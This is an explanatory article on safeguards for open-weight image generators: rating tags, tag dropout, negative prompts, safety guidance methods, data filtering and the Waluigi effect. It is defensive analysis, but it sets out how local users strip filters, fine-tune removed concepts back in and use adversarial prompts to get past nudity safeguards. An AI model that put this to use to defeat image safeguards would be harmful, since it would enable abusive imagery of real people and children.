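# Safety mechanisms for open-weight text-to-image models: rating tags, fine-tuning controls and red-teaming

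## What is an open-weight image model, and why is it hard to make safe?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training, determine what it can draw. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in prompts over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

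Open-weight image generation became popular in August 2022 with the release of Stable Diffusion, developed by researchers at LMU Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI. Stable Diffusion could run on a home graphics card, unlike its rivals DALL-E and Midjourney, which ran only as cloud services. It came with a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks images and blocks some of them, but anyone running the code at home could remove it. Developers who publish weights have since looked for protections that are harder to remove. Most of these change how the model learns or how it generates images.

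### How a diffusion model learns to draw

Most open-weight image models are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Training repeats one short exercise a very large number of times. In each round the training program

1. takes an image and its caption from the dataset;
2. picks a noise level at random and mixes that much random static into the image;
3. feeds the noisy image, the noise level and the caption to the network, which outputs a guess at the static;
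4. compares the guess with the static it really added, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the squared error.

Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write the mixing step as

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where *a* sets the noise level. Near 1, the image is almost clean. Near 0, it is almost pure static.

A noise prediction also gives an estimate of the picture, because the program can subtract the noise and rescale what is left. To make a new image, the sampler (the program that runs the finished model) starts from pure static, gets a noise prediction, removes part of that noise, and repeats. The starting static contains no picture, so the caption and what the network learned in training determine the broad content. If many training images with a certain word in the caption were nudes, that word will tend to produce nudity, whether or not the user wanted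 it.

Stable Diffusion and its successors run this process on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands into pixels at the end. Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise. Maleki and Pourmoazemi show that the straight-line version of flow matching gives the same procedure as a standard diffusion sampler once the time variable is rescaled. For safety purposes, one description can mostly cover both methods.

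A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the caption into lists of numbers that the image network uses at every step. Early Stable Diffusion versions used the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. FLUX.2, a 2025 model family from the German company Black Forest Labs, instead uses the language model Mistral Small, and the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* credits the change with much better handling of long, multi-clause prompts. A good encoder gives similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings. This helps with drawing, but it also makes a list of banned words a weak safeguard, because a paraphrase can carry the same request.

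### Guidance and negative prompts

A network trained this way follows prompts rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed at Google. During training they replaced the label with an empty one at random, some fixed fraction of the time. (Stable Diffusion's developers did the same with 10% of captions in the last rounds of training.) One network thus learns to make two predictions, with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the program computes both and combines them:

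guided = empty + s × (prompted − empty)

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes, and the guidance scale *s* multiplies it. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the empty prediction cancels out, leaving only the prompted one. Above 1, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the sampler also moves away from the unprompted result. Suppose that for one value in the image the empty prediction is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.5. With s = 5 the guided value is 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, well above either prediction. Ho and Salimans found that raising the scale improves image quality but reduces variety.

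A negative prompt is text the user wants the sampler to steer away from. It takes the place of the empty prompt:

guided = negative + s × (prompted − negative)

People use negative prompts to avoid mangled hands and nudity. At s = 1, the negative prompt cancels out. If the prompt and the negative prompt describe the same thing, the bracket is zero, leaving the plain prediction for the content the negative prompt was meant to avoid. So a negative prompt shifts the prediction by an amount that depends on the scale and the rest of the prompt, but it can't rule out any content. The user also fills it in, and can leave it blank.

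### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of images. A hospital might fine-tune a model on scans, and an illustrator might use drawings in one style. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety, to stop a model from drawing a particular concept, but the same procedure can teach a model a concept that its developer left out.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes much less because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Where the model has a grid of numbers W, LoRA uses W + B × A, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. If W is 3,072 by 3,072, it holds about 9.4 million numbers. A rank-16 correction, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds about 98,000, or 1% as many. The result is a small file that people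 can share separately and attach to the model when they run it.

Developers encourage fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the announcement of an open-weight model released in October, describes a base version "built for fine-tuning", with LoRA training tools ready on the day of release.

### Where a developer can intervene

There are seven places to put a safeguard, running roughly from the start of a model's life to the end.

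| Point | What the developer can do | What a local user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove unwanted images before training | Add such images back by fine-tuning |
| Captions | Label images, for example by how explicit they are, so that words select between them | Choose the words |
| Weights | Fine-tune a concept out before release | Fine-tune it back in |
| Sampling | Set defaults, such as a guidance scale and a negative prompt | Change them |
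| Output filter | Supply a classifier that checks prompts or finished images | Delete it, or never install it |
| Licence | Prohibit some uses and require a filter | Ignore the terms, at some legal risk |
| Hosting | Filter, log and ban on its own service; ask other sites to take things down | Run a copy that is already on disk |

Someone running the model at home can remove the output filter and change the sampling defaults in minutes, for free. Hosting controls don't apply to them, and although the licence is still legally binding, the software doesn't enforce it. The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the data, captions and weights. A user can undo these only by training the model further, which takes images, some skill and computing time. How much protection these safeguards provide depends on how much of each is needed, which has to be measured.

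In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released an image model called Qwen-Image. The team used another AI model to write captions for its training images, according to the technical report quoted in *Qwen-Image* (Willison, 2025). When software writes the captions, the developer decides which features of an image they mention, and therefore which features a user can later request or exclude by name.

Most developers that take the problem seriously add safeguards at several stages. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives an unusually full list of those used for FLUX.2. The company filtered several categories of nude and pornographic images from the training data, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, to remove known child sexual abuse material. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. Its licences for the most capable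 open-weight models prohibit unlawful use and require filters, which it supplies. On its own hosted service, it runs further filters and reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. After release, it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests.

Black Forest Labs also writes that standard moderation during deployment can eliminate "most, if not all" of the weaknesses that remain in its models for the two most serious categories of content. That may well be true when a business installs the filters, but someone who wants prohibited images and has the model on a home computer will leave them out.

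### The kinds of content at issue

"Unsafe" covers images that have little in common beyond somebody's wish to prevent them.

Some images are provocative but lawful, such as a swimsuit photograph, a pin-up drawing or a rude caricature of a politician. These are unsuitable for a children's drawing app, but an art student may want all of them. Adult content, meaning nudity and sex between adults, is lawful in many countries, and many users of open-weight models want it. It becomes a problem when it reaches children or appears when a user asked for something else. Whether an image of violence or hate is acceptable depends heavily on its purpose. For example, a picture of a wound can belong in a first-aid manual, and a racist poster can belong in a history lesson.

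Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means synthetic sexual or nude images of real people who did not agree to them. The harm depends on who is shown and whether they consented, but an image doesn't show whether someone consented. A nudity classifier gives the same score to an invented adult and to somebody's colleague. When Cinder, an outside firm, tested Black Forest Labs' models, its human labellers therefore checked both whether the image showed a person undressed and whether that person was still identifiable from the prompt, an uploaded photograph or general knowledge. Image editing makes the problem worse because the user supplies the photograph. Current models often include editing. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), for example, describes a single download that both generates and edits images.

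Developers would not want to allow child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for any audience or in any setting. Cinder's labellers identified it by apparent age together with nudity anywhere in the frame or other sexual, suggestive, abusive or obscene features. A model can produce such material without having seen it in training. Black Forest Labs gives this as a reason to filter the training data, since a user may combine separately lawful features into an unlawful image. The same reasoning is an argument for removing lawful adult nudity from the data, so protecting children conflicts directly with adults' freedom to depict adult nudity.

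This is why a single rule works badly. A rule strict enough for CSAM would, if applied to everything, also block figure drawing and many medical images. A user-controlled setting suits adult content, where the aim is to show people only what they asked for, but it is useless against NCII because the person who controls the setting is the one doing the harm. Black Forest Labs, for example, focused its pre-release testing of FLUX.2 on NCII and CSAM, while its hosted service also filters hate, gore and depictions of self-harm. People who run the model locally don't have the hosted service's filters for these broader categories.

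### What open weights change, and why people want them

A company has more control over a hosted model than an open-weight one. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (December 3, 2026) offers the company's newest model through its own interface, from 1.5 cents an image, and lets businesses license FLUX weights to run themselves. If someone finds a way to make the hosted version produce abusive images, the company can patch it that afternoon, search its logs and close accounts. It at least knows which businesses have licensed the weights.

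Developers lose all of those controls when they release a model for public download. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that others can run its models without oversight or safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and can modify them or build them into other systems. If a weakness comes to light after release, the company cannot withdraw every copy, and releasing a better version does not fix the copies people already have.

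Hardware is hardly an obstacle to running these models anymore. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein, with 5.6 billion weights, runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory and makes a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on a mid-range gaming card.

There are good reasons to publish the weights anyway, though the most detailed arguments tend to come from companies that publish. The plainest reason is privacy, since a clinic or a law firm can edit images without sending them to anybody, and Black Forest Labs mentions customers who must keep data on their own machines. People can also customise the models, and have adapted Stable Diffusion to medical imaging, anime and even generating music. Research, including safety research, depends on open weights because nobody outside the developer can test a method of changing the weights without having them.

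Another argument for open weights is that they promote competition. Black Forest Labs argued in February 2026 that open models let anyone from "kitchen table startups" to the largest enterprises build new tools, and called itself the only European and American lab releasing frontier open-weight models for visual generation. That claim was soon outdated, as Ideogram and Nvidia both had entries among the better open models by summer. But newcomers catching up so fast fits the argument that open models help competition.

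An open-weight model gives its users privacy because the developer can't monitor them. No design can keep a clinic's use private and still let the developer monitor an abuser who downloads the same model. A developer who publishes weights has accepted this and can only try to make the model itself less useful for abuse.

### The models in use in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* scores models by which of two images people prefer, and marks those with open weights. Its newest entries date from September 2026. The best open-weight model is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in 18th place with 1,035 points, against 1,195 for the leader, a closed OpenAI model. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means viewers would prefer the OpenAI image about seven times in ten. The next open-weight models are Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev], with Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct,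 Nvidia's Cosmos3 and HiDream-O1-Image not far behind.

Qwen-Image-2.1 is small for how highly it ranks. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that it has 7 billion weights and generates an image in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Qwen released a variant, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, under a research licence, according to its model page on the hosting site Hugging Face.

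FLUX 3 Image Klein came out too late for that ranking. Black Forest Labs placed it first among open models in its own tests, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 and the 12.9-billion-weight Krea 2. Artificial Analysis lists versions of Krea 2 but does not mark them as open. The Chinese company MiniMax also offers an open-weight model for generating and editing images, MiniMax-H3-Image, under its own licence.

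In November Nvidia published Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research and evaluation only. Instead of using diffusion, the model builds a picture piece by piece, the way a language model builds a sentence (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*). Safeguards that alter noise predictions would need rethinking for this model because it doesn't predict noise.

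A quality ranking is a poor guide to which models people run. Black Forest Labs wrote in February that its founding team had contributed three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with over 400 million downloads between them. Several of those founders had built Stable Diffusion before they started the company. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, is last in the Artificial Analysis table with 455 points, but it still has its open-weights label and download link.

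## How do rating tags steer what a model draws?

A rating tag is a word in a caption or prompt that indicates how sexual or explicit an image is. The developers of anime-style models could use existing rating tags, because the illustration archives they trained on already had one for every picture. The best-known archive is Danbooru, a public website where volunteers post drawings and tag the characters, the artist and even details such as hair ribbons. It holds more than 8 million images, according to *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on a family of open-weight anime models from the company Onoma AI.

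Danbooru allows pornography and relies on ratings to keep it apart from everything else. Volunteers now rate each image general, sensitive, questionable or explicit. General images are safe to view at work, explicit ones openly depict sex, and revealing clothes and simple nudity fall in between. The *Anime Danbooru Rating Dataset* contains over 1.2 million images sorted into these four groups. Danbooru used to have only three ratings, and the mildest, "safe", included swimsuits, according to *Danbooru2021*, the documentation for an earlier public copy of the archive.

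### From a drawing to a caption

Suppose that in 2021 someone posted a drawing of one girl, a well-known game character, holding an umbrella in the rain. Volunteers rated it general, and it scored higher than 70% of comparable posts. Illustrious's training program puts the tags in a fixed order:

person count, character, rating, general tags, artist, score, year

The caption would be something like "1girl, *character name*, general, umbrella, rain, smile, *artist name*, good quality, recent". The "general tags" in the list are ordinary descriptive tags, unrelated to the general rating. "Good quality" covers roughly the 60th to the 82nd percentile of scores, and "recent" covers 2021 and 2022.

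Park and colleagues took this order from NovelAI, which runs a hosted anime image generator. In NovelAI's V3 and older models, tags have more effect the earlier they come in the prompt. If Illustrious behaves the same way, putting the rating third gives it an advantage over dozens of descriptive tags. Park and colleagues believe the fixed order works like instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests by showing it examples. They did not test the order separately.

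The model then trains on the drawing and its caption in the usual way, by predicting the noise added to the drawing. The caption hardly matters when there is little noise, because the girl's raincoat is still visible, but it becomes the best clue to what she is wearing when noise hides nearly everything. In a vast number of training images, "general" accompanies clothed figures and "explicit" accompanies naked ones, so the model makes smaller errors if it uses these tags, and training adjusts its weights to do so.

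The network learns the tag "general" from the drawings that carry it, without being given a definition, so the tag comes to stand for whatever those drawings have in common. That may include a drawing style or a type of background as well as clothes.

### Why Illustrious never drops provocative tags

Few users type 40 tags, so developers prepare models for short prompts with tag dropout, which means randomly leaving tags out of captions during training. Dropout is also meant to stop a model from relying too closely on particular captions. Illustrious has used an elaborate version since v1.0. For an image with 40 tags, the program keeps 12 of them 30% of the time, 16 of them 20% of the time, six of them 10% of the time and four of them 4% of the time.

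Park and colleagues found that ordinary dropout occasionally led to provocative images. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 10% of the training images are explicit and the program drops their "explicit" tag 30% of the time. Then 3% of all training examples are explicit images whose captions don't mention it. Another 90% are images that were never explicit. Among captions without the tag, the explicit share is

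0.03 / (0.90 + 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.93 ≈ 3.2%

A model that faithfully reproduced its training data would therefore draw an explicit image for about one in 31 prompts that didn't ask for one. That rate would be zero if the program never dropped the tag.

Individual prompts can also differ greatly from the average. A character popular with pornographic artists might have 60% explicit pictures. With the same 30% dropout, explicit pictures would make up 0.18 / (0.40 + 0.18), or 31%, of those captioned without the tag. A prompt containing only her name would then produce an explicit picture nearly a third of the time.

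Illustrious's dropout schedule would make the problem worse if it applied to rating tags. If the program chooses the surviving tags at random and keeps the whole caption in the remaining 36% of cases, a given tag on a 40-tag image would disappear about 45% of the time, and the 3.2% would rise to 4.8%.

Park and colleagues exempted provocative tags from every form of tag dropout, so an image with such a tag always keeps it. They had in mind the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching a model one behaviour can make the opposite easy to bring out, and wanted the network to learn provocative concepts separately. They report that leaving these tags out of the prompt, or controlling them through guidance, "effectively prevented" provocative or inappropriate images. They don't list the exempt tags, so it is unclear whether "general" is among them.

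They also tried protecting the names of characters and artists from dropout only some of the time. The model learned to tell characters apart better, but it sometimes drew specific characters that nobody had requested, so partial protection evidently does not stop all of the leakage.

### What happens to the empty prompt

Classifier-free guidance relies on training with some empty captions, which can conflict with a rule that the program must never drop certain tags. Park and colleagues give no rate for emptying whole captions and don't say whether protected tags are kept when a caption is emptied.

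If the program can delete entire captions, including ratings, the network learns its prediction for an empty prompt from the whole dataset, including explicit images. If the program always keeps provocative tags, no explicit image has an empty caption, so the network learns that prediction only from milder images. If it also keeps "general", no caption is empty, and the prediction is left over from the model the developers started with.

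A model that learns its prediction for an empty prompt from milder images is safer for someone who types nothing. The effect on other prompts is less clear, because guidance exaggerates the difference between the prediction for the user's prompt and the prediction for an empty one. This pushes an innocent prompt away from explicit content if the empty-prompt prediction is partly explicit, but gives it no extra push if that prediction is already clean.

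The empty prompt has another flaw in Illustrious. The text encoder reads 77 tokens (small pieces of text) at a time, and the program fills the unused places with padding. Park and colleagues found that this padding carried a lot of information about composition, because the network had trained on it like any other text. An empty prompt is almost entirely padding, so it isn't neutral.

They compare the padding with the random strings they had attached to some captions to absorb image features the tags don't describe. Untagged nudity would be such a feature, though they don't report finding it there. They recommend leaving the padding out of the training calculation for future models.

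### Using the tags at generation

A user who wants clean images can put "general" in the prompt, which Park and colleagues recommend as a simple control, or put the explicit tag in the negative prompt. The two methods affect different parts of the guidance formula.

Take a single value in the estimated picture and pretend that higher numbers mean more nudity. (A real model spreads nudity over thousands of values, none of which has so neat a meaning.) Let the guidance scale be 6, inside the range of 5 to 7.5 that Park and colleagues used for their samples. An innocent prompt gives 0.5. The empty prompt gives 0.6, because some of the images behind it are explicit. The guided result is

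0.6 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.0

Now the user puts the explicit tag in the negative prompt. Its prediction, 0.8, replaces the empty one:

0.8 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −1.0

This is a much stronger push away from nudity. If the empty prediction had been a clean 0.5, the result without the negative prompt would have stayed at 0.5 at any scale. So the negative prompt helps most in a model whose empty prediction is already clean.

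Adding "general" lowers the prompted prediction instead. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the result with an ordinary empty prompt is 0.6 + 6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.6, and with both controls it is −1.6. Stronger steering isn't always better, because values far outside the range the network was trained on tend to produce garish colours and broken anatomy.

Putting "general" in the prompt has an advantage over using a negative prompt because it still has an effect at a guidance scale of 1. Some fast models run at that setting, where the negative prompt cancels out.

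Neither control reliably prevents nudity, because a prompt can combine "general" with words the network associates with nudity. That combination is rare in the training data, since an honest rater would not have tagged such an image "general", and the result depends on which association is stronger.

### Rating words in other models

Other tag-trained models have similar controls but use different words. According to the documentation for *Animagine XL 3.1*, another anime model, Danbooru's "general" rating becomes the prompt word "safe" and "questionable" becomes "nsfw", while "sensitive" and "explicit" keep their names. A user who puts only "explicit" in the negative prompt has therefore not named the questionable images, many of which are also unsuitable for children. "Safe" is also stricter here than in Danbooru's old scheme, where it included swimsuits.

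Developers also recommend different uses of rating tags. The suggested negative prompt for Animagine XL 3.1 begins with "nsfw". Its successor, Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025), keeps the same four rating words but includes none of them in its suggested negative prompt. Instead, one sample prompt contains "safe" after the character and the series. SanaeLab's *SanaeXL anime V1.0* recommends "sensitive" for ordinary prompts, so people who copy the recommended settings are asking for mildly suggestive images, perhaps without knowing it.

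The sample negative prompts in Onoma AI's *Illustrious XL v0.1* include a tag for gore but no tag for sexual content. The company fine-tuned a separate GUIDED variant for safety and recommends it for normal use.

More recent models have not settled on a standard. *OOO_ANIMA-29B-V10*, an anime model published by the developer oron1208 in August 2026, was fine-tuned on about 600,000 images and has a pair of control tokens that turn a "safe mode" on and off. The sample prompt uses the word "safe" rather than either token, and the developer doesn't explain what happens if a user turns safe mode on and also asks for something explicit. The same developer's earlier *OOO_Anima*, fine-tuned on about 53,000 images, used the four familiar words. The developer noted that they "can affect outputs", which is probably about as strong a claim as anyone can support.

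### How reliable are the tags?

Park and colleagues state that the method "effectively prevented" provocative images, but they report no violation rate (the share of test outputs that break a stated policy) and don't compare models trained with and without the protected tags. They tested Illustrious with Elo and TrueSkill, two rating systems originally used for games, to rank models by which images people prefer. They also used CCIP, which measures whether two pictures show the same character. None of these tests measures how often a model produces unwanted nudity.

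Later documents don't supply the missing information. Onoma AI's *Illustrious-XL-v1.1* reports an Elo score of 1,617, compared with 1,571 for the previous version, based on 400 responses, but it doesn't discuss rating tags. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NovelAI trained a model on about 6 million tagged images, but the body of the report doesn't mention safety.

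The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A tester could generate images from a few thousand innocent prompts under four conditions: with the "general" tag, with a negative prompt, with both and with neither. Each prompt would use the same starting noise in all four. Human reviewers or a rating classifier could then count the failures in each condition.

Until someone does this, the case for rating tags rests on the arithmetic of dropout, which assumes perfect labels. Suppose volunteers give 5% of explicit images a milder rating. With 10% of the dataset explicit and no dropout, the share of explicit images among captions without the tag is 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. That is much lower than 3.2%, but the developer can't remove it by changing a training setting.

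No one knows how often volunteers get ratings wrong, but their other tags are messy. In *Volunteers wanted*, a call for help cleaning up Danbooru's tags, the developer of an automatic tagging program estimates that a typical image has about 28 tags, when a careful person would give it more than 50. The developer, who has individually cleaned some 2 million tags, also finds that volunteers are inconsistent when they must divide a continuous quantity into steps, such as "long hair" and "very long hair". Ratings from general to explicit also divide a continuous quantity into steps, and I would be surprised if volunteers were more consistent about what counts as suggestive than about hair length.

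A model can also link tags that often appear together. The tagging developer warns that when a few characters dominate a tag, a model learns the character instead of the concept. Park and colleagues had this problem with "doctor", which on Danbooru is both a profession and the name of a character, and an early Illustrious model confused the two. Similarly, if a character's or artist's name appears mostly on explicit drawings, using it in a prompt can make the model draw nudity. The "general" tag then has to outweigh the name, but few training images have both tags.

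Quality tags such as "masterpiece" can also affect how explicit an image is. If explicit drawings get higher scores and nobody corrects for it, adding "masterpiece" to a prompt makes nudity slightly more likely. Park and colleagues noticed that scores varied between rating categories and switched to percentiles within a moving window to set their quality tags. Animagine XL 3.1's developers also took ratings into account when setting quality tags. Ossa and colleagues reduced the weight of images with very common tags during training, which helps a model learn rare tags but does not separate two tags that usually occur together.

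### Safety guidance without tags

Most general-purpose models have no rating tags, but safety guidance can steer them in a similar way during sampling, using concepts the model already knows. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced the idea in Safe Latent Diffusion (2023). At each step, the sampler makes one prediction for the prompt, one for an empty prompt and one for a fixed description of unsafe content, and moves the image away from the last. This resembles a built-in negative prompt, except that the empty-prompt prediction stays in the formula instead of being replaced.

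*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) identifies a weakness in this design, which relies on a single description of unsafe content to determine what to avoid, how to recognise it, which correction to make and how long to apply it. That works for blatant cases, but when harmless and unwanted features mix, as they might in a picture of a life-drawing class, the correction can be too weak to remove the nudity or so broad that it ruins the picture.

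The new method, DSC, adds to an existing safeguard and determines at every step whether to apply a further correction. It finds the unwanted direction by comparing the prompted prediction with the unsafe one, and finds what the user's request contributes by comparing the prompted prediction with the empty one. It then evaluates two possible corrections, a strong one and a gentler one that protects the request. A correction qualifies only if it is compatible with the request and does not overlap with it too much. DSC applies the qualifying correction that best matches the unwanted direction. If neither qualifies, it adds no correction to the original safeguard.

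The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three public sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. An image counted as a failure if a nudity detector gave it a probability above 0.6. The table shows results on the set where the unprotected model failed most often and on a broader test of seven kinds of content, such as hate and violence. It also shows image quality on everyday prompts, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. SAFREE, another safeguard, filters unsafe meanings out of the encoded prompt.

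| Safeguard | Nude images, hardest prompt set | Average probability of inappropriate content | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 22.3% | 25.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 88.1% | 17.0% | 36.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + DSC | 16.9% | 13.1% | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 60.1% | 15.3% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 16.7% | 8.8% | 21.0 |

Safe Latent Diffusion on its own did little to stop these prompts. DSC made a large difference and added only 0.16 seconds to the roughly five that SAFREE needs per image on a data-centre graphics card. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced SAFREE's failure rate on a different prompt set from 27.8% to 3.8%. Images matched everyday prompts slightly less well with DSC than with either safeguard alone. A more serious limitation is that the prompts came from existing collections, so the results don't show how DSC would perform against prompts designed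 to defeat it.

The signal can also come from outside the model. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished picture, measures its similarity to phrases such as "violence" and "nudity", and corrects the picture only if the similarity passes a threshold. On about 16,000 images from prompts prone to sexual, violent or harassing content, the share with detected nudity fell from 15.9% to 5.3%. A model fine-tuned to remove the concept did somewhat better, at 4.0%.

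In one variant, which used a list of purely sexual concepts to avoid, nudity fell to 6.6%, but the share of images flagged by a general classifier for inappropriate content unexpectedly rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that steering away from sex may have lowered image quality and made some pictures disturbing in other ways. A rating tag could have the same problem, since a drawing without nudity can still be gruesome.

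### Conditioning on a user profile

A four-step rating describes only crudely what somebody wants to see, because a person may accept violence but dislike nudity, or the reverse. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rating with a profile of the user.

Lei and colleagues had no real user profiles, so they invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of physical and mental health. They used a language model to determine which kinds of content each user should not see and to turn each profile into a list of numbers. They then added small layers to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL to feed the profile into the image network alongside the prompt, and trained only these layers.

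Training used pairs of images, each with a harmful image and a harmless version of the same scene. If the prompt was harmless, the harmless image was always the right answer. If the prompt asked for harmful content, the right answer was the harmful image only when the user's profile allowed that content, and otherwise the harmless one. This is conditional training, like the use of rating tags, but it uses a user profile instead of a label.

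Lei and colleagues tested five representative profiles, from permissive to strict. On a standard set of risky prompts, Stable Diffusion XL produced inappropriate content with a probability of 0.31. The most permissive profile reduced this to 0.18 and the strictest to 0.05. Image quality worsened, with FID rising from 22.0 to 34.1 under the strictest profile. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did as well as the most permissive profile on the same prompts, with better image quality and no training.

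The method did less well at personalisation. An image passed if a language model judged that it avoided what the user's profile ruled out without censoring what the profile allowed. With Stable Diffusion XL, 58.8% of images passed for users from the training set and 64.3% for new users. Lei and colleagues also tested a competing method that trains one standard into the model for everybody, adding the profile to the prompt as text, and it scored 57.0% and 60.3%. The personalised method therefore scored about two to four percentage points higher, but more than a third of its images still failed.

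The profiles are also stereotypes. The language model's instructions include forbidding sexuality, self-harm and violence for anyone under 18 or with an unstable mental condition, and considering a ban on hate and propaganda for Muslims, Christians and Buddhists. Real people don't follow such rules, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not capture the complexity of real ones. Asking people what they want to avoid would be more accurate, and they wouldn't have to disclose their religion or health.

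### Who holds the switch?

These methods all depend on whoever controls the software. A school or a children's app can insert the tag "general" into every prompt, fix the negative prompt and lock the profile. Users then can't change the settings, but they can still try to get around them by rewording their prompts.

Rating tags may even help someone who wants to make abusive images, since a model with well-separated ratings responds more reliably to "explicit". Safety guidance is a sampling setting, and Carvajal Reyes and colleagues concede that a sufficiently expert user might turn theirs off. They propose fine-tuning the model to follow the corrected path by itself, which would put the safeguard into the weights.

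## Is it safer to label unsafe training images or to remove them?

A rating tag is useful only in a model that has trained on explicit images. A developer could instead delete those images before training, which is known as data filtering. For each image, the developer must choose between labelling it, which trains the model to draw whatever it shows, and deleting it, so that the model learns nothing from it.

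The argument for labelling is that a model can avoid a concept more precisely if it has learned the concept well. A model trained on thousands of images tagged "explicit" makes clearly different predictions for that tag and for an empty prompt, so a negative prompt that steers away from the tag has a strong effect. If the model has trained on almost no such images, the two predictions are nearly the same, and the negative prompt does little to suppress any nudity the filter missed.

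Park and colleagues treat bad drawings the same way. They deleted as few comics and low-quality pictures as they could, although many developers remove them, and tagged the lowest-scoring 8% "worst quality". Illustrious can therefore imitate a crude doodle when a user wants one, and other users can avoid that style by putting the tag in the negative prompt.

The argument for removal is that a model can't easily generate content that was missing from its training data. This matters more when the weights are open, because anyone can run the model at home. If the unsafe images were only labelled, that person can type "explicit" in the prompt to get more like them. If they were removed, the person has to find such images and train the model further.

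In theory, rating mistakes harm labeling and removal equally. If a developer uses the same ratings to delete images, the explicit images that volunteers rated too mildly stay in the training set. They make up the same share of the remaining images as they would among the images without an explicit tag under labeling. The two methods should therefore differ mainly in how well a user can steer the model away from explicit content and in what the model produces when someone asks for it.

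### The Waluigi argument

In support of labelling, Park and colleagues cite a company's blog on the "Waluigi effect". Cleo Nardo introduced the idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.) Nardo was writing about chatbots, and claimed that training one to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite.

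Nardo offers several explanations. One is that rules tend to appear in text alongside examples of people breaking them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants probably has members who want to discuss them, and a language model learns that pattern. Another is that stories pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, such as the dog-loving couple and Cruella de Vil in *101 Dalmatians*.

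The other explanation is that it takes a lot of information to describe a trait such as politeness, but very little to say whether a character has it or its opposite. Suppose each trait takes 1,000 bits to describe and one more bit to give its direction. A character with five traits then takes 5,005 bits to specify from scratch. Once training has produced the polite, honest version, specifying the rude, dishonest one takes only five more bits.

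Only the information argument applies to image models, because they don't continue a plot. It fits rating tags rather well. Once a model has learned a character, a pose and a rating scale, a user can get an explicit picture instead of a clean one by changing one word in the prompt. That counts against labelling if the aim is to make explicit images hard to produce.

Park and colleagues took Nardo's argument as a reason never to drop provocative tags, but the arithmetic of tag dropout supports that rule much better.

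The effect may not arise here. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a response on the same forum, suggests that training for a simple property won't make its opposite easier to produce if the data already contained both. Danbooru contains huge numbers of both clean and explicit drawings, so a model trained on it can draw explicit images whether or not it learns the word "general". Nardo relied on theory, other people's results and odd behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and didn't run an experiment. I would give the argument little weight on either side.

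### Evidence from language models

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) directly compared labelling and removal for text. It tested conditional training, which trains a model on both wanted and unwanted examples, with labels that can select between them later. The experiments used small models with 124 million weights and three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code.

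For toxicity, the procedure was as follows.

1. A classifier scored every sentence in the training data.
2. The training program put one marker before sentences that scored well and another before the rest.
3. The model trained on all of the text, markers included.
4. At generation, the researchers started the model with the marker for good text.

For the filtering method, they deleted documents with a poor average score and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal.

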